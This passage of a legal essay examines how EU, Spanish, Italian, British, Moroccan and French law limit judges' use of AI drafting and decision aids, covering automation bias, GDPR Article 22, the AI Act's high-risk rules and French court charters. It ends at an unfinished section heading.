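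The evidence is preliminary. GPT-5 nano's answers when Eve was violent varied greatly between runs, and about 11 per cent of its runs produced no usable answer. Harašta and colleagues present the results as descriptive. They were interested mainly in people who ask chatbots for legal help, and they used small or older models. Still, a family judge who asked such a model for a proposal would face the same problem.

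Worledge and colleagues found no comparable effect in Los Angeles. In 155 debt cases, they replaced the defendants' names with names typical of women and men from four racial groups. The assistant's average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. The assistant was checking whether a document contained a date or an address, which leaves much less room for prejudice than dividing a child's time between two parents. The researchers did not test the effect of addresses and spending patterns, which can also hint at race or sex.

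Reviewing single drafts is a poor way to catch this kind of error. A judge who sees only a proposal to give Eve 22 per cent of the care may find it lenient but defensible, and cannot know that the model would have given Adam 2 per cent. The pattern appears only if someone runs the same case repeatedly with the names changed, which a court could do before it introduces a tool.

### Judges' unknown catch rate

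None of these studies gave sitting judges incorrect LLM drafts and counted how many the judges corrected. Such an experiment would have to use invented files to protect real litigants, and judges who know they are being studied may read more carefully than they do when they are tired and have many small cases left to decide.

Researchers would also need to know the right answer. The trained annotators in Los Angeles disagreed about some requirements in roughly one case in ten, even though they followed detailed guidelines on mostly factual points. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the true, unbiased outcome of many decisions will be difficult, if not impossible, to identify, which makes automation bias hard to prove in a particular case. Researchers could avoid this problem by planting an undisputed error, such as a wrong date, but the test would then measure only how well judges catch obvious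 errors.

Even a reliable catch rate would not settle a dispute under Article 22, because the rate covers many drafts, while a litigant challenges one ruling. A judge who catches nine wrong drafts in ten may have signed the judgment in the landlord's case without opening the file. Another judge may have spent an hour on the inventories and wrongly agreed with the draft about the scratches, but a human would still have decided that case.

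## New statutes on AI in courts, 2023 to 2026

Between December 2023 and September 2025, Spain, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Italy each passed a law that affects what courts may do with AI, without waiting for evidence on how many wrong drafts judges catch. The Spanish, EU and Italian laws are written on the assumption that a person will correct the AI's errors. The British law makes it easier to use AI without such a person.

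The most detailed of the new statutes is the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024, which resembles product safety law. It places most duties on the *provider*, the company or public body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and fewer on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, such as a court. Article 22 of the GDPR applies when somebody makes a decision about a person, whereas much of the Act applies before a system is used in any decision.

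### Which court tools are high-risk

The Act permits high-risk AI systems only if they meet requirements on accuracy, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight. Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. Point 8(a) covers AI meant to help a judicial authority with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" and with applying the law to a particular set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration.

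That wording covers most of the work on the deposit case. A tool that finds earlier rulings on deposits is researching the law, and a tool that works out what the undated photographs prove is interpreting facts. The wording does not mention writing reasons, but a model can hardly explain why the landlord must pay without applying the law to the lease and the inventories.

Recital 61 justifies the classification by the risk of bias, error and opacity. It adds that AI may support judges but not replace them, because final decision-making "must remain a human-driven activity". However, no article of the Act bans replacing judges with AI, and a recital cannot create such a ban. Annex III refers only to systems that "assist" a judicial authority, so it covers a program that helps a judge more clearly than one that decides deposit claims by itself. The CJEU would very probably treat both as high-risk,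 but Article 22 of the GDPR would still be the clearest obstacle to letting the program decide.

One prohibition in the EU AI Act comes close to the French rule on personality. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits. The word "solely" makes this ban much weaker than the French rule. A program that combines a personality test with a criminal record could fall outside Article 5, but a French judge still could not base a sentence on its assessment of the defendant's personality.

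### The exceptions in Article 6(3)

Purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments before publication, are not high-risk under recital 61. Article 6(3) also exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. It lists four kinds of task that qualify.

| Exempt task | Example from the deposit case | Where the exemption becomes doubtful |
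|---|---|---|
| A narrow procedural task | Sorting letters by date | Sorting claims into strong and weak |
| Improving work a person has finished | Polishing reasons the judge has written | Writing reasons from a one-line instruction |
| Detecting departures from earlier decisions | Flagging an unusual award after the judge has fixed it | Showing the usual award beforehand |
| Preparing for an assessment | Translating or indexing the file | Summarising the disputed evidence |

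The second exemption seems to cover a drafting aid only if the judge supplies the substance of the reasoning as well as the result. If a judge tells the model in one line who wins and why, the decision is made but the reasons are still incomplete. A supplier could argue that the model only improves a completed decision. A critic could reply that the model has to choose which evidence to mention and how to apply the rule, which is what point 8(a) describes.

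Courts will probably rely most on the exemption for preparatory tasks. Recital 53 lists indexing, searching, linking data and translating documents as examples, but does not mention summaries. A summary that leaves out the first inventory can change the outcome of the deposit case, so calling it "preparatory" should not be enough to exempt it.

None of the four exemptions applies if the system profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, so a tool that infers from three late payments that the tenant is unreliable is always high-risk. Reporting the landlord's complaint that the tenant is careless does not evaluate anyone, but an LLM can do both in the same paragraph.

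Providers assess for themselves whether an exemption applies and must document their reasons. Article 6(5) required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but the Commission missed that deadline. The guidelines could settle many everyday questions about summaries and search tools, although they would not bind the CJEU.

Classification under Annex III also depends on a system's *intended* purpose, and providers of general chatbots normally do not intend them for courts. Article 25 partly addresses this by placing the provider's duties on anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A court that told its judges to draft rulings with an ordinary office chatbot could therefore become responsible for technical documentation on a model it did not build. It is uncertain whether the same would apply to one judge using a private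 account.

### Oversight, notice and explanation

Under Article 14, a provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Under Article 26, the court must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

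Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find it odd that only the provider has a duty to enable awareness of the bias, since it arises among the people who use the system and depends partly on how their organisation works. A software company can put a warning above every draft, but it cannot reduce the caseload of a judge who has thirty deposit cases a week. They also observe that a system is not classed as high-risk just because its design is likely to cause over-reliance.

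Awareness of automation bias may not help much, since judges in the JudgeGPT trial used the chatbot as a decision aid despite warnings. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards now being prepared refer to current research on the bias. That would at least let a court ask a supplier for evidence of how people use the tool, not just a warning label.

Other duties could help litigants more. Before using a high-risk system, a court generally has to assess how the system would affect fundamental rights. The court must also keep any automatically generated logs that it controls for at least six months. If the system makes or helps to make decisions about people, Article 26(11) of the EU AI Act requires the court to tell them that it is being used. The landlord in the deposit case would then learn that a model had been involved. Article 22 of the GDPR has no general rule that guarantees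 this when a judge really makes the decision.

Article 86 adds a right to an explanation from the deployer of a high-risk system, covering the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the right to an explanation in *Dun & Bradstreet*, it does not require a solely automated decision, so a landlord could ask for an explanation even if the judge had spent an hour checking the draft. EU or national law may create exceptions, and the secrecy of judicial deliberation is an obvious reason for one.

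The Act gives regulators little power over judges. Article 74(8) assigns supervision of court tools to data protection authorities or bodies with comparable independence. They can examine the supplier's product but not how a judge uses it, because their work may not interfere with courts acting in their judicial capacity.

### When the Act and Article 22 give different answers

The AI Act does not change the GDPR, and under recital 63, meeting the Act's high-risk requirements does not make a use lawful under other legislation. A court that complies with either law can therefore still violate the other.

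| Situation | AI Act, once the high-risk duties apply | Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| A program follows rules written by people, calculates the deposit and issues the order alone | Outside the Act, because the program is not an AI system | Breach unless an exception applies |
| An approved model proposes outcomes, and a trained judge signs them without opening the files | The supplier and the court can have all their documents in order | Breach unless an exception applies, because the review is only a token gesture |
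| A judge asks an unapproved model for an outcome, then studies the file and decides independently | Breach of the duties on high-risk systems | No breach |

The first program is outside the Act because the Act defines AI as a system that infers how to produce its output. Ordinary software that subtracts a repair bill from €900 does not do that. Under Article 22, the technology does not matter, only whether a person took part in the decision.

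In the second situation, the Act does more to make oversight possible than to ensure that it happens. The judge has the training, the authority and a button for rejecting the draft. Arguably, the court must also ensure that its judges use them, and if judges repeatedly signed drafts without checking them, that would be good evidence that the court had organised the work badly. Under Article 22, however, the result depends on what the judge actually did.

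French law can prohibit a use of AI that the AI Act and GDPR Article 22 do not. Suppose an approved system evaluates a mother's temper in a custody case, and the judge weighs that evaluation against a social worker's report and the hearing. The AI Act permits the system as high-risk, and Article 22 does not apply because the judge made the decision. The ruling still breaches the first paragraph of Article 47 if it is based partly on the evaluation.

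### High-risk duties postponed to December 2027

The high-risk duties for court tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed two "digital omnibus" laws, one amending the AI Act and the other amending the GDPR and several other laws. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) says the AI Act amendments help companies while keeping the Act's main provisions and risk-based approach. Parliament approved these amendments in June 2026, and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted them on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

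The duties for the uses listed in Annex III, including those in courts, now begin on 2 December 2027. The rules for classifying systems as high-risk are postponed too. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, so a landlord who invoked it today would probably fail. Tools already in use when the duties begin may have longer. The Act as adopted in 2024 gives public authorities until 2 August 2030 to make such tools comply, unless a significant design change triggers the duties earlier.

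Companies had asked for more time partly because the technical standards were late, and it is hard to comply with a requirement for "appropriate" accuracy before anyone has defined what that means. The delay is a problem for courts because they are choosing their tools and forming their habits now. For at least another year, the legal limits on a judge's use of a decision aid in the EU will come mainly from Article 22, procedural law and national rules.

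### The proposed rewording of Article 22

The second omnibus is still a proposal, and Article 22 has not changed. The table compares the current wording of Article 22 with the Commission's version and the Council of the EU's compromise draft of 21 May, *Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Element | GDPR today | Commission, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening rule | A "right not to be subject to a decision" that is solely automated | A decision "may be based solely on automated processing", but only where an exception applies | A "right not to be subject to a decision" again |
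| Contract exception | The decision must be "necessary" for the contract | Necessary "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means" | Recital 38: a possible human decision "does not prevent" an automated one |
| Authorisation by law | Allowed with suitable safeguards | The same | The same |
| Explicit consent | Allowed with minimum safeguards | The same | The same |

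AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to move away from a general ban. The opening rule changes little logically, because "allowed only if" forbids the same decisions as "forbidden unless", and the CJEU already reads the present text as a prohibition. The concern is that courts, which usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, might read conditions for a permission more generously.

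The change to the contract exception matters more in practice. At present, a company may struggle to argue that automation is necessary if a person could do the job equally well. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Commission's proposals to four past disputes about workers' data. Under the proposals, Uber could have argued in the Amsterdam case about closed accounts that its contracts with drivers made automated fraud detection necessary, even though a human could have made the decision. The recital in the Council's draft keeps much of this idea. It says that controllers should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective *automated* solutions, so they do not have to consider whether a human could decide instead.

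EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, feared that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention as a formality. In its later *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early Council text that seemed to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Commission justifies the package as a simplification that it expects to save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, as Turki reports.

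The new contract exception would have little effect on judgments but more on private dispute platforms. A tenant who signs up with an online arbitration service has a contract with it, and the service could argue that automated awards are necessary to perform that contract. In France, the 2019 rule on dispute platforms would still require a person to take part.

A different passage may pose a greater risk to litigants. Controllers can already refuse excessive requests for access to personal data. The Council's May draft would let them do so if they can show an abusive intention, and recital 35 gives the example of a request made to harm a judicial procedure. A landlord who asks for the drafting log in order to appeal is not harming a procedure, but a court that does not want to release the log could argue otherwise.

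The European Data Protection Board and the EDPS issued a joint opinion on the package on 10 February 2026. White reports that they opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which the head of the EDPS said "would significantly narrow the concept". The definition matters to any court that replaces the parties' names with codes before sending files to a supplier. Under the Commission's wording, the coded files might no longer have been personal data in the supplier's hands, in which case the supplier would have had no GDPR duties for them. The member states sided with the Board and the EDPS on the definition.

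The Council of the EU settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and expects Parliament to agree on its own position in February. The two institutions must then negotiate a common text. The May draft leaves the directive on criminal matters for later, so Article 11 of that directive and the French provision based on it would stay unchanged for now.

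### Spain and the validated draft

Spain's Royal Decree-law 6/2023 of 19 December 2023, which predates the AI Act, covers machine drafts and distinguishes automated from assisted acts. Under Article 56, court systems may automate simple steps that require no legal interpretation, such as numbering pages, archiving closed cases or declaring that a ruling has become final. A declaration of finality can have legal effects, but it follows from a date and the absence of an appeal, and the decree-law provides the legal authorisation that GDPR Article 22 requires.

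Article 57 covers *assisted acts*, in which the system drafts all or part of a complex document, possibly by algorithm. The draft becomes a judicial decision only when the competent judge or official validates the final text, under their own responsibility and with the legally required signature. The system may generate a draft only if the user wants one, and the user must be free to change all of it.

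The article also allows the draft to serve as the *fundamento* (the Spanish counterpart of the French *fondement*) or support of a ruling. The two rules do not contradict each other, because the Spanish one concerns documents in general. But a Spanish judge can openly base a ruling on a draft that a French judge would have to check for any such evaluation.

Making the draft optional is sensible because a judge can read the file and form a view before generating a draft, which reduces the risk of anchoring. However, Article 57 does not require this order or define validation, so a judge who clicks "sign" after ten seconds has validated the text just as one who reads the whole file has. If a ruling signed that quickly breaches Article 22, Article 57 does not make it lawful, because it authorises only drafts, not automated rulings.

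### Italy and the decisions reserved to the judge

When courts use AI, Article 15 of Italy's law 132 of 23 September 2025 always reserves to the judge every decision on interpreting and applying the law, evaluating facts and evidence, and adopting the ruling. The Ministry of Justice regulates the use of AI for organising courts, simplifying judicial work and carrying out administrative tasks. Until the AI Act is fully in operation, the ministry also authorises trials and use of AI in the ordinary courts.

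In the deposit case, the judge therefore has to decide what the photographs prove, whether the landlord bears the burden of proof, and who pays. The Italian rule is more precise than Spain's validation requirement because it covers how a judge reaches a conclusion, which others cannot see. A judge who lets a model assess the evidence breaks the part of the Italian rule on evidence, even if the judge complies with the last part by personally signing the order.

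It is less clear whether Article 15 forbids a model to *propose* an assessment. Read literally, it does not, since a proposal is not a decision and the judge remains free to reject it. On a stricter reading it could, because reserving decisions to the judge means little if the judge always follows the proposal. Italian courts will face the same problem of proof as other courts, and Article 15 does not specify what happens to a ruling that breaches it.

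| Rule | What it tests | Does a model's proposed outcome pass? | What remains hard to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, Article 57 | Whether a judge validated the final text | Yes, after validation | Whether the judge examined it |
| Italy, Article 15 | Whether the judge decided each part of the case | Probably, if the judge really decides | Who evaluated the evidence |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether a person had real influence | Yes, if review is meaningful | How the judge worked |

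Neither national rule can weaken Article 22, since EU law takes precedence. The rules are useful in practice because they make it clear to judges that a generated text is only a draft, or that the evidence is the judge's responsibility. A disciplinary body or appeal court can also refer to them without first working through European data protection law.

### The British relaxation and Vos's proposal

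The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. Organisations may now rely on most legal grounds for processing data when they make solely automated decisions with significant effects. They must tell people about such decisions, let them comment and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. A stricter rule, close to the old one, still applies to decisions based on sensitive data.

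The same law defines a solely automated decision as one taken with "no meaningful human involvement", a point the EU text leaves to guidelines. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful. These could clarify the term or, if drafted carelessly, allow a quick glance to count as meaningful review.

Data protection law would therefore no longer be the main obstacle to an automated judgment on a deposit claim in London. If the tenant's letter mentioned a wheelchair, however, the decision would rest partly on health data, and the stricter rule for such data would apply. A program would also need authority to decide claims, which has to come from legislation on courts and procedure.

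Geoffrey Vos, who became Master of the Rolls and head of civil justice in England and Wales in 2021, argued in October 2026 for using AI to resolve civil disputes. In a June 2023 speech to the Law Society of Scotland, he had already said that he expected machines to take very minor decisions first. He said the parties must know which decisions a machine has taken and must always be able to appeal to a human judge. He also doubted that people would accept machine decisions on intensely personal matters such as the welfare of children.

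There are good arguments for this. Small claims in England and Wales took close to a year on average to reach trial in 2025, and a tenant who needs €900 for the next flat may prefer a fairly reliable answer this week. Some people never bring a claim because of the cost and the wait, so a comparison with a careful human judge matters little to them. The Los Angeles experiment also gives some support to automating simple document checks, but not to letting a machine weigh disputed accounts.

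The argument is stronger on openness. An openly automated ruling is more honest than a signed one that nobody reviewed, because a landlord who knows the decision was automated can ask for a human to decide.

The difficulty is the appeal, which the landlord must be able to afford and which must include a fresh review of the evidence. Automation would increase the number of rulings, and appeals against even a small share of them could take up the time it was supposed to save. A court might then be tempted to use a model for the appeals too.

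An EU member state could try Vos's approach under the present Article 22 by using the exception for decisions authorised by law.

### The Moroccan circular

A circular from Morocco's judicial council, the Conseil supérieur du pouvoir judiciaire (CSPJ), limits AI to preparatory work and does not allow it to replace the judge, as La Nouvelle Tribune reported on 1 December in *Le CSPJ encadre l'usage de l'intelligence artificielle par les juges* (2026). Judges must check laws, references and case law against official sources. They may not enter protected court documents, or personal data that identify the parties, into applications that lack adequate security. *Intelligence artificielle dans les tribunaux marocains* (Islah, 2026) describes the rules as binding on judges and meant to protect case files.

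The circular also bars AI as an aid to judicial decisions *de manière absolue et sans réserve*, "absolutely and without reservation", but the newspaper's French wording is ambiguous about what that phrase modifies. If it describes the ban, a judge may never ask a model who should win, which would be stricter than anything in the Spanish or Italian laws. The phrase could instead describe the forbidden reliance, so that a judge may ask but may not simply accept the answer. That rule would resemble the European test of meaningful involvement.

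The council's reasons are the judge's independence, the risk that a tool distorts the judge's own assessment, and uncertainty about how far the judge's responsibility extends. An absolute ban protects against this distortion better than a duty to review, because the experiments on wrong advice suggest that people can abandon a correct judgment after seeing a machine's mistake. A ban is also simpler to teach, but it is just as hard to enforce, since a judge who privately asks a chatbot for an outcome leaves no trace in the file. It also loses the chance to catch errors with a good model.

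La Nouvelle Tribune reports that in Morocco the council, the public prosecution service and the Ministry of Justice are also preparing a national AI system, which would draw on case files, legislation and Court of Cassation rulings under the council's supervision. The courts hold about 160 million files, of which officials have catalogued nearly 8 million in the past three years.

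## French courts adopt language models, 2024 to 2026

France does not appear to have passed a law like Spain's or Italy's on how judges may use AI. The Data Protection Act and the GDPR set the legal limits, and since 2024 the courts and the justice ministry have added reports and ethics charters.

French courts were slower than lawyers to get generative AI tools. According to the Sénat's December 2024 report *L'intelligence artificielle générative et les métiers du droit*, court staff had not yet received any, while at least thirty companies were already selling them to the legal professions. Specialised products cost €50 to €200 a month per user, and the Paris bar had agreed to buy one for its smallest firms, which employ about 13,000 lawyers. Courts expected lawyers' use of these tools to bring more cases and longer, more complicated submissions, as had happened when procedures went digital.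 Judges might have to read those submissions without such tools of their own.

The senators blamed years of underinvestment in court computing. At a congress in October 2025, the president of the Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), a judges' union, said computing had been a major irritant in the ministry for decades. The president called the expectations raised by the ministry's AI announcements immense, and did not ask the ministry to slow down.

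### The Cour de cassation's five groups of uses

The Cour de cassation was better prepared than other courts because it employs its own data scientists. In 2019 they designed software that removes names from rulings before publication. In 2020 the court introduced a tool that helps send each appeal to the right civil chamber, and later worked on finding rulings that contradict each other.

The working group whose doubts about decision aids appear in the opening section began work in May 2024 and reported in April 2025. It sorted possible uses of AI into five categories.

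| Group | Example | Main function |
|---|---|---|
| Structuring documents | Marking the statutes and rulings that a brief cites | Searches |
| Registry work | Tasks specific to the court's clerks | Varies |
| Analysing submissions | Finding linked appeals, mapping the main points of a dispute | Searches and summarises |
| Using legal databases | Answering questions in ordinary language, comparing rulings | Searches |
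| Helping with drafting | Making style uniform, reusing text from similar cases | Drafts |

The group recommended starting with simple uses such as marking citations, which costs little, raises no major legal difficulty and makes the other tools work better. It thought searching for precedents and linked appeals justified a larger investment. It was most cautious about drafting tools for *serial litigation*, meaning large numbers of nearly identical disputes, where it saw a strong benefit but major ethical, legal and technical difficulties.

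Suppose a company that owns 400 flats deducts a €150 cleaning fee from every deposit under the same clause in its leases. Once a judge has held the clause invalid, a tool could draft the other 399 judgments in an afternoon. But the tool must first classify all 399 cases as part of the series. If one tenant signed a later lease with a different clause, including that case in the series settles the result before the judgment is drafted. In that tenant's case, the tool is a decision aid, although its designers may regard it as a drafting aid.

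A joint ethics council of judges and lawyers addresses the same risk in *Intelligence artificielle générative et vigilance déontologique dans l'exercice professionnel des magistrats* (2025). It wants a person to check how the tool has classified the cases and warns against excessive standardisation. Checking 399 classifications takes much less time than writing 399 judgments, but the check is only effective if the reviewer reads the leases.

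The Cour de cassation's working group, which had doubts about decision aids, said they would raise especially acute questions in a court of last resort. Its view is weak evidence of what other courts would think, because judges at the Cour de cassation rule on points of law, usually after a colleague has studied the case in depth. A judge with thirty deposit cases a week might well see decision aids differently.

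The group also set a condition that goes further than Article 22. A person must take part at every stage, from analysing the file to writing the ruling, and AI may help only occasionally, at the judge's request. A system that prepared a draft for every new file overnight could satisfy Article 22 if judges reviewed the drafts properly, but it would fail the group's condition because nobody had asked for the drafts.

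The group expected most court uses to fall outside the AI Act's high-risk category because the exceptions are many and fairly broad. That is plausible for a tool that marks citations, but much less so for a generative tool that writes reasons from a case file.

In October 2026, the Cour de cassation announced the ethics charter that the report had called for. The charter's stated aim is to regulate AI beyond what the legislation requires, given the particular role of a judge of cassation. Other courts have acted separately. The Paris court for economic activities, which hears business disputes, had its own charter by autumn 2025, according to DWF's *Newsletter Tech / Data* (2025).

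### The justice ministry's assistant

Most French judges will depend on tools from the justice ministry, which runs the ordinary courts' computer systems. In June 2025 a working group led by Haffide Boulakras, deputy director of the national school for judges, gave the minister a three-year plan, *L'IA au service de la justice* (Ministère de la Justice). The group had collected 60 possible uses from staff and selected 12 as priorities. It also acknowledged that some people in the justice system were already using public chatbots at work and that the ministry could no longer ignore this.

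The plan begins with a secure assistant for all judges and staff. Built on a general LLM, it would extract information, summarise and draft. The ministry would also buy licences for commercial legal search tools. In 2026 and 2027 it would add transcription and specialised modules, including one to summarise case files in detail and one to help draft decisions. From 2028 it would publish an annual report on the effects of AI in the justice system.

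Boulakras's group saw no reason for the ministry to take up "predictive justice", except to show its limits and counter any harmful effects. The Sénat's report had opposed judges' use of predictive software because it would conflict with the human nature of judging and probably make case law rigid and uniform.

Refusing predictive software does not fully prevent prediction, because a judge can ask a drafting module for a judgment without entering a result, and the module will then supply a likely one with reasons. The Ministère de la Justice's roadmap lists only "help with drafting decisions", which does not rule this out. Requiring the judge to enter the result before the module starts would be a small change to the software and would do more to prevent this than a general promise of human control.

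The plan also seems to be running late. The assistant was due in 2025, but in September 2026 the justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, still described developing a "sovereign", or French-controlled, AI as one of four projects then starting. Archimag's *Zéro papier, IA, nouveaux services en ligne* (2026) reports that Darmanin wanted it to relieve judges and clerks of their most repetitive tasks.

Another of the four projects is to end the use of paper. The AI depends on this because a model can summarise only digitised files. Courts started with cases of sexual and domestic violence in the summer of 2026, and the ministry hoped to digitise such files nationwide by December. It did not create a team to manage the change for civil cases until 1 September. Deposit disputes may therefore have to wait, although they are simpler than these criminal cases and mistakes in them do less damage.

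### The Conseil d'État's charter

The administrative courts, which hear disputes between people and public authorities, have the most detailed rules. The Conseil d'État set them out in a December 2025 charter, the *Charte d'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle au sein de la juridiction administrative*, which applies to judges, clerks and interns.

The charter's first principle is that AI never decides. This excludes much more than automated judgments, since AI also may not interpret a legal rule, establish or assess facts, apply a rule to a case, carry out legal reasoning or propose a solution to a dispute. Read literally, this bans every decision aid, whatever the judge does afterwards. The charter therefore excludes all high-risk systems.

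The charter's practical advice is sensible and draws on the same psychology as the experiments on wrong advice. It recommends thinking about a question before asking a chatbot, because someone who starts with the chatbot's answer ends up checking that answer instead of writing their own. It also warns that chatbots tend to confirm the assumptions in a user's question. If an adviser copies a chatbot's survey of case law into a note and the survey misses the leading decision, the adviser alone is responsible.

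Staff may still open public chatbots on their work computers, but they may give an external tool only public information, because the charter treats typing something into a chatbot as roughly equivalent to publishing it on the internet. They may ask a chatbot to translate a public document or find the amendment that introduced a provision into a law, but not to summarize a party's brief, compare medical reports, or correct the spelling in a finished judgment.

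This confidentiality rule probably does more at present to keep language models out of decisions than Article 22 or Article 47, because a judge who cannot give a chatbot the facts cannot usefully ask it who should win. A breach is also easier to prove, since it occurs as soon as the document leaves the court and does not depend on showing what the judge was thinking.

### New servers and a growing caseload

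The protection weakens once a court has its own secure model. The Conseil d'État announced in *Rentrée 2026*, a statement of 9 September 2026, that it was buying dedicated servers and creating an AI assistant for the administrative courts. It will also test functions that help with analysing claims, examining the parties' legal arguments and drafting. It plans to introduce all this in late 2026 and 2027. franceinfo's *Face à l'explosion des contentieux administratifs* reports that six million euros has been released for AI tools.

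The reason is the caseload. First-level administrative courts received 257,000 new cases in 2023 and 370,000 in the twelve months before the announcement, an increase of 44 per cent. In those twelve months, new cases rose by 20 per cent and judgments by 15 per cent. Marc Guillaume, head of the Conseil d'État since May 2026, expected half a million cases a year before long.

The new tests are hard to reconcile with the charter. Nine months earlier, the Conseil d'État had said that no project under consideration involved interpreting facts or law, and had committed itself to systems for preparatory tasks that cannot affect the outcome. A tool that examines legal arguments may or may not fit that commitment, depending on what it does with them. Suppose a foreign student makes six arguments against an order to leave France. Listing the arguments and finding the documents relevant to each is preparatory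 work, but labelling five of them unfounded and one serious is assessing the law. Those labels also come close to proposing the result, because a single good argument can be enough to annul the order.

The announcement is consistent with either tool. The charter describes itself as a first version and allows for more precise rules on in-house systems, so the court could resolve the conflict openly by restricting the tool or amending the commitment. Leaving the text unchanged while practice gradually departs from it would be worse.

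By December 2026, the main French tools and plans looked like this.

| Tool | Status | Function |
|---|---|---|
| Routing tool, Cour de cassation | Introduced in 2020 | Recommends a chamber |
| Search for conflicting rulings, Cour de cassation | Developed by its own team | Searches and summarises rulings |
| Commercial legal search, justice ministry | Licences planned for 2025 | Searches |
| General assistant, justice ministry | Planned for 2025, still in development in September 2026 | Searches, summarises and drafts |
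| Specialised modules, justice ministry | Planned for 2026 and 2027 | Summarise files and help draft decisions |
| Assistant, administrative courts | Planned for late 2026 and 2027 | Not yet specified |
| Trial functions, administrative courts | Planned for late 2026 and 2027 | Analyse claims and arguments, help draft |

None of these tools is officially meant to recommend who should win. The ministry's drafting module and the Conseil d'État's tool for examining arguments are the two most likely to do so in practice.

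### Article 47 in the official documents

The official documents barely address the French rule on personality. The Sénat's report groups Article 47 with Article 22 and describes both as bans on decisions based exclusively on automated processing. That is accurate for the second paragraph of Article 47 but omits the first, which was written specifically for courts. The Cour de cassation's summary of its findings discusses the AI Act and the GDPR, including the health data in many court files, but does not mention Article 47.

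The Conseil d'État's charter quotes the first paragraph word for word to support the general principle that a human must decide. It contains no separate advice on tools that evaluate personality.

This is a gap because these documents usually rely on a human check, which does not make a ruling lawful under the first paragraph of Article 47. Suppose a court is reviewing the expulsion of a man whom the authorities consider a danger to public order. The judge asks an assistant to summarize the file, and the summary adds that the man is impulsive and unlikely to change. Under the charter, the judge would verify this remark, but Article 47 may forbid relying on it at all. A lawyer for the state could answer that nobody intended the assistant to evaluate personality. A sentence telling judges to delete such remarks, and to instruct the assistant not to make them, would avoid the dispute.

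### Who could enforce the bans

The CNIL can't investigate how a judge decided a case, even if the landlord loses the €900 case and suspects that the judge signed a model's draft without reading it.

A law of 21 May 2024, which deals mainly with online safety, fills part of that gap. It provides for separate data protection supervisors attached to the Cour de cassation, the Conseil d'État and the Cour des comptes, which audits public accounts. Each supervisor is responsible for judicial data processing in its own branch. The landlord could therefore complain to the supervisor at the Cour de cassation, but that supervisor cannot overturn a judgment. The arrangement meets the CJEU's concern that nobody outside the judiciary should put pressure on judges, though it means that judges are supervised by other judges. None of the three supervisors appears to have published a decision on a judge's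 use of an LLM.

The AI Act also requires supervision, and the Cour de cassation's working group wanted the authority that France chooses to supervise AI in the courts to fully carry out its role. The group also raised the possibility of an ethics committee for judicial AI. It stressed that the committee would have to be independent because it would advise on tools that judges use when deciding cases.

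Only a higher court can set the judgment aside. In a larger case, the landlord could appeal, and the court of appeal would re-examine the facts and the law. Proving what the first judge did would then matter less, because the landlord would get a new decision either way. Busy appeal judges may also prefer to correct the result without asking how the first judge reached it.

With €900 at stake, the landlord can only go to the Cour de cassation, which reviews points of law. A breach of Article 22 or Article 47 is a point of law, but the landlord would have to show it from the judgment and the case file. The landlord has a more direct argument under ordinary procedure. Article 447 of the Code of civil procedure requires the judges who heard the case to deliberate on it themselves, and Article 458 makes a judgment void if they did not. A judge who adopted a model's answer without considering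 the case has arguably not deliberated. This argument does not depend on personal data, profiling or whether a draft is a "decision".

It runs into the same problem of proof, because Article 448 makes deliberations secret. A judgment's record of the judges' own actions also has special evidential force. A party who disputes that record normally has to bring a separate claim of forgery, which would be unwise for a landlord who has only a suspicion.

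The Cour de cassation has overturned judgments whose reasons merely reproduced one party's written arguments with small changes of style, because such reasons give only the appearance of reasoning and cast doubt on the court's impartiality. The losing party could prove the copying by comparing the two texts. The same approach could work against a judge who signed a model's draft, but only if the losing party had the draft. The analogy is imperfect, since a model is not a party to the case, so copying from it does not suggest bias towards the winner. However, the existing case law might apply directly if the winner's lawyer wrote the submissions with an LLM and the judge's model repeated them closely.

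The remaining option is to discipline the judge. The Conseil supérieur de la magistrature (2025), which handles complaints against judges in the ordinary courts, published a new ethics charter. It describes the charter as a reference and an aid to reflection, leaves the final choice to the judge's conscience and encourages judges in doubt to consult the head of their court. Breaching the charter is therefore not automatically misconduct.

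A judge who uploaded a confidential file to a public chatbot would be fairly easy to discipline, because the upload is an identifiable act. It is harder to discipline a judge for signing unread drafts. French law treats a serious and deliberate breach of an essential procedural safeguard as misconduct only once a final court decision has established the breach. The litigant would therefore first have to win the difficult case about how the judge worked. Even if the disciplinary complaint then succeeded, the landlord would still owe €900.

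### How a party would learn that a judge used a model

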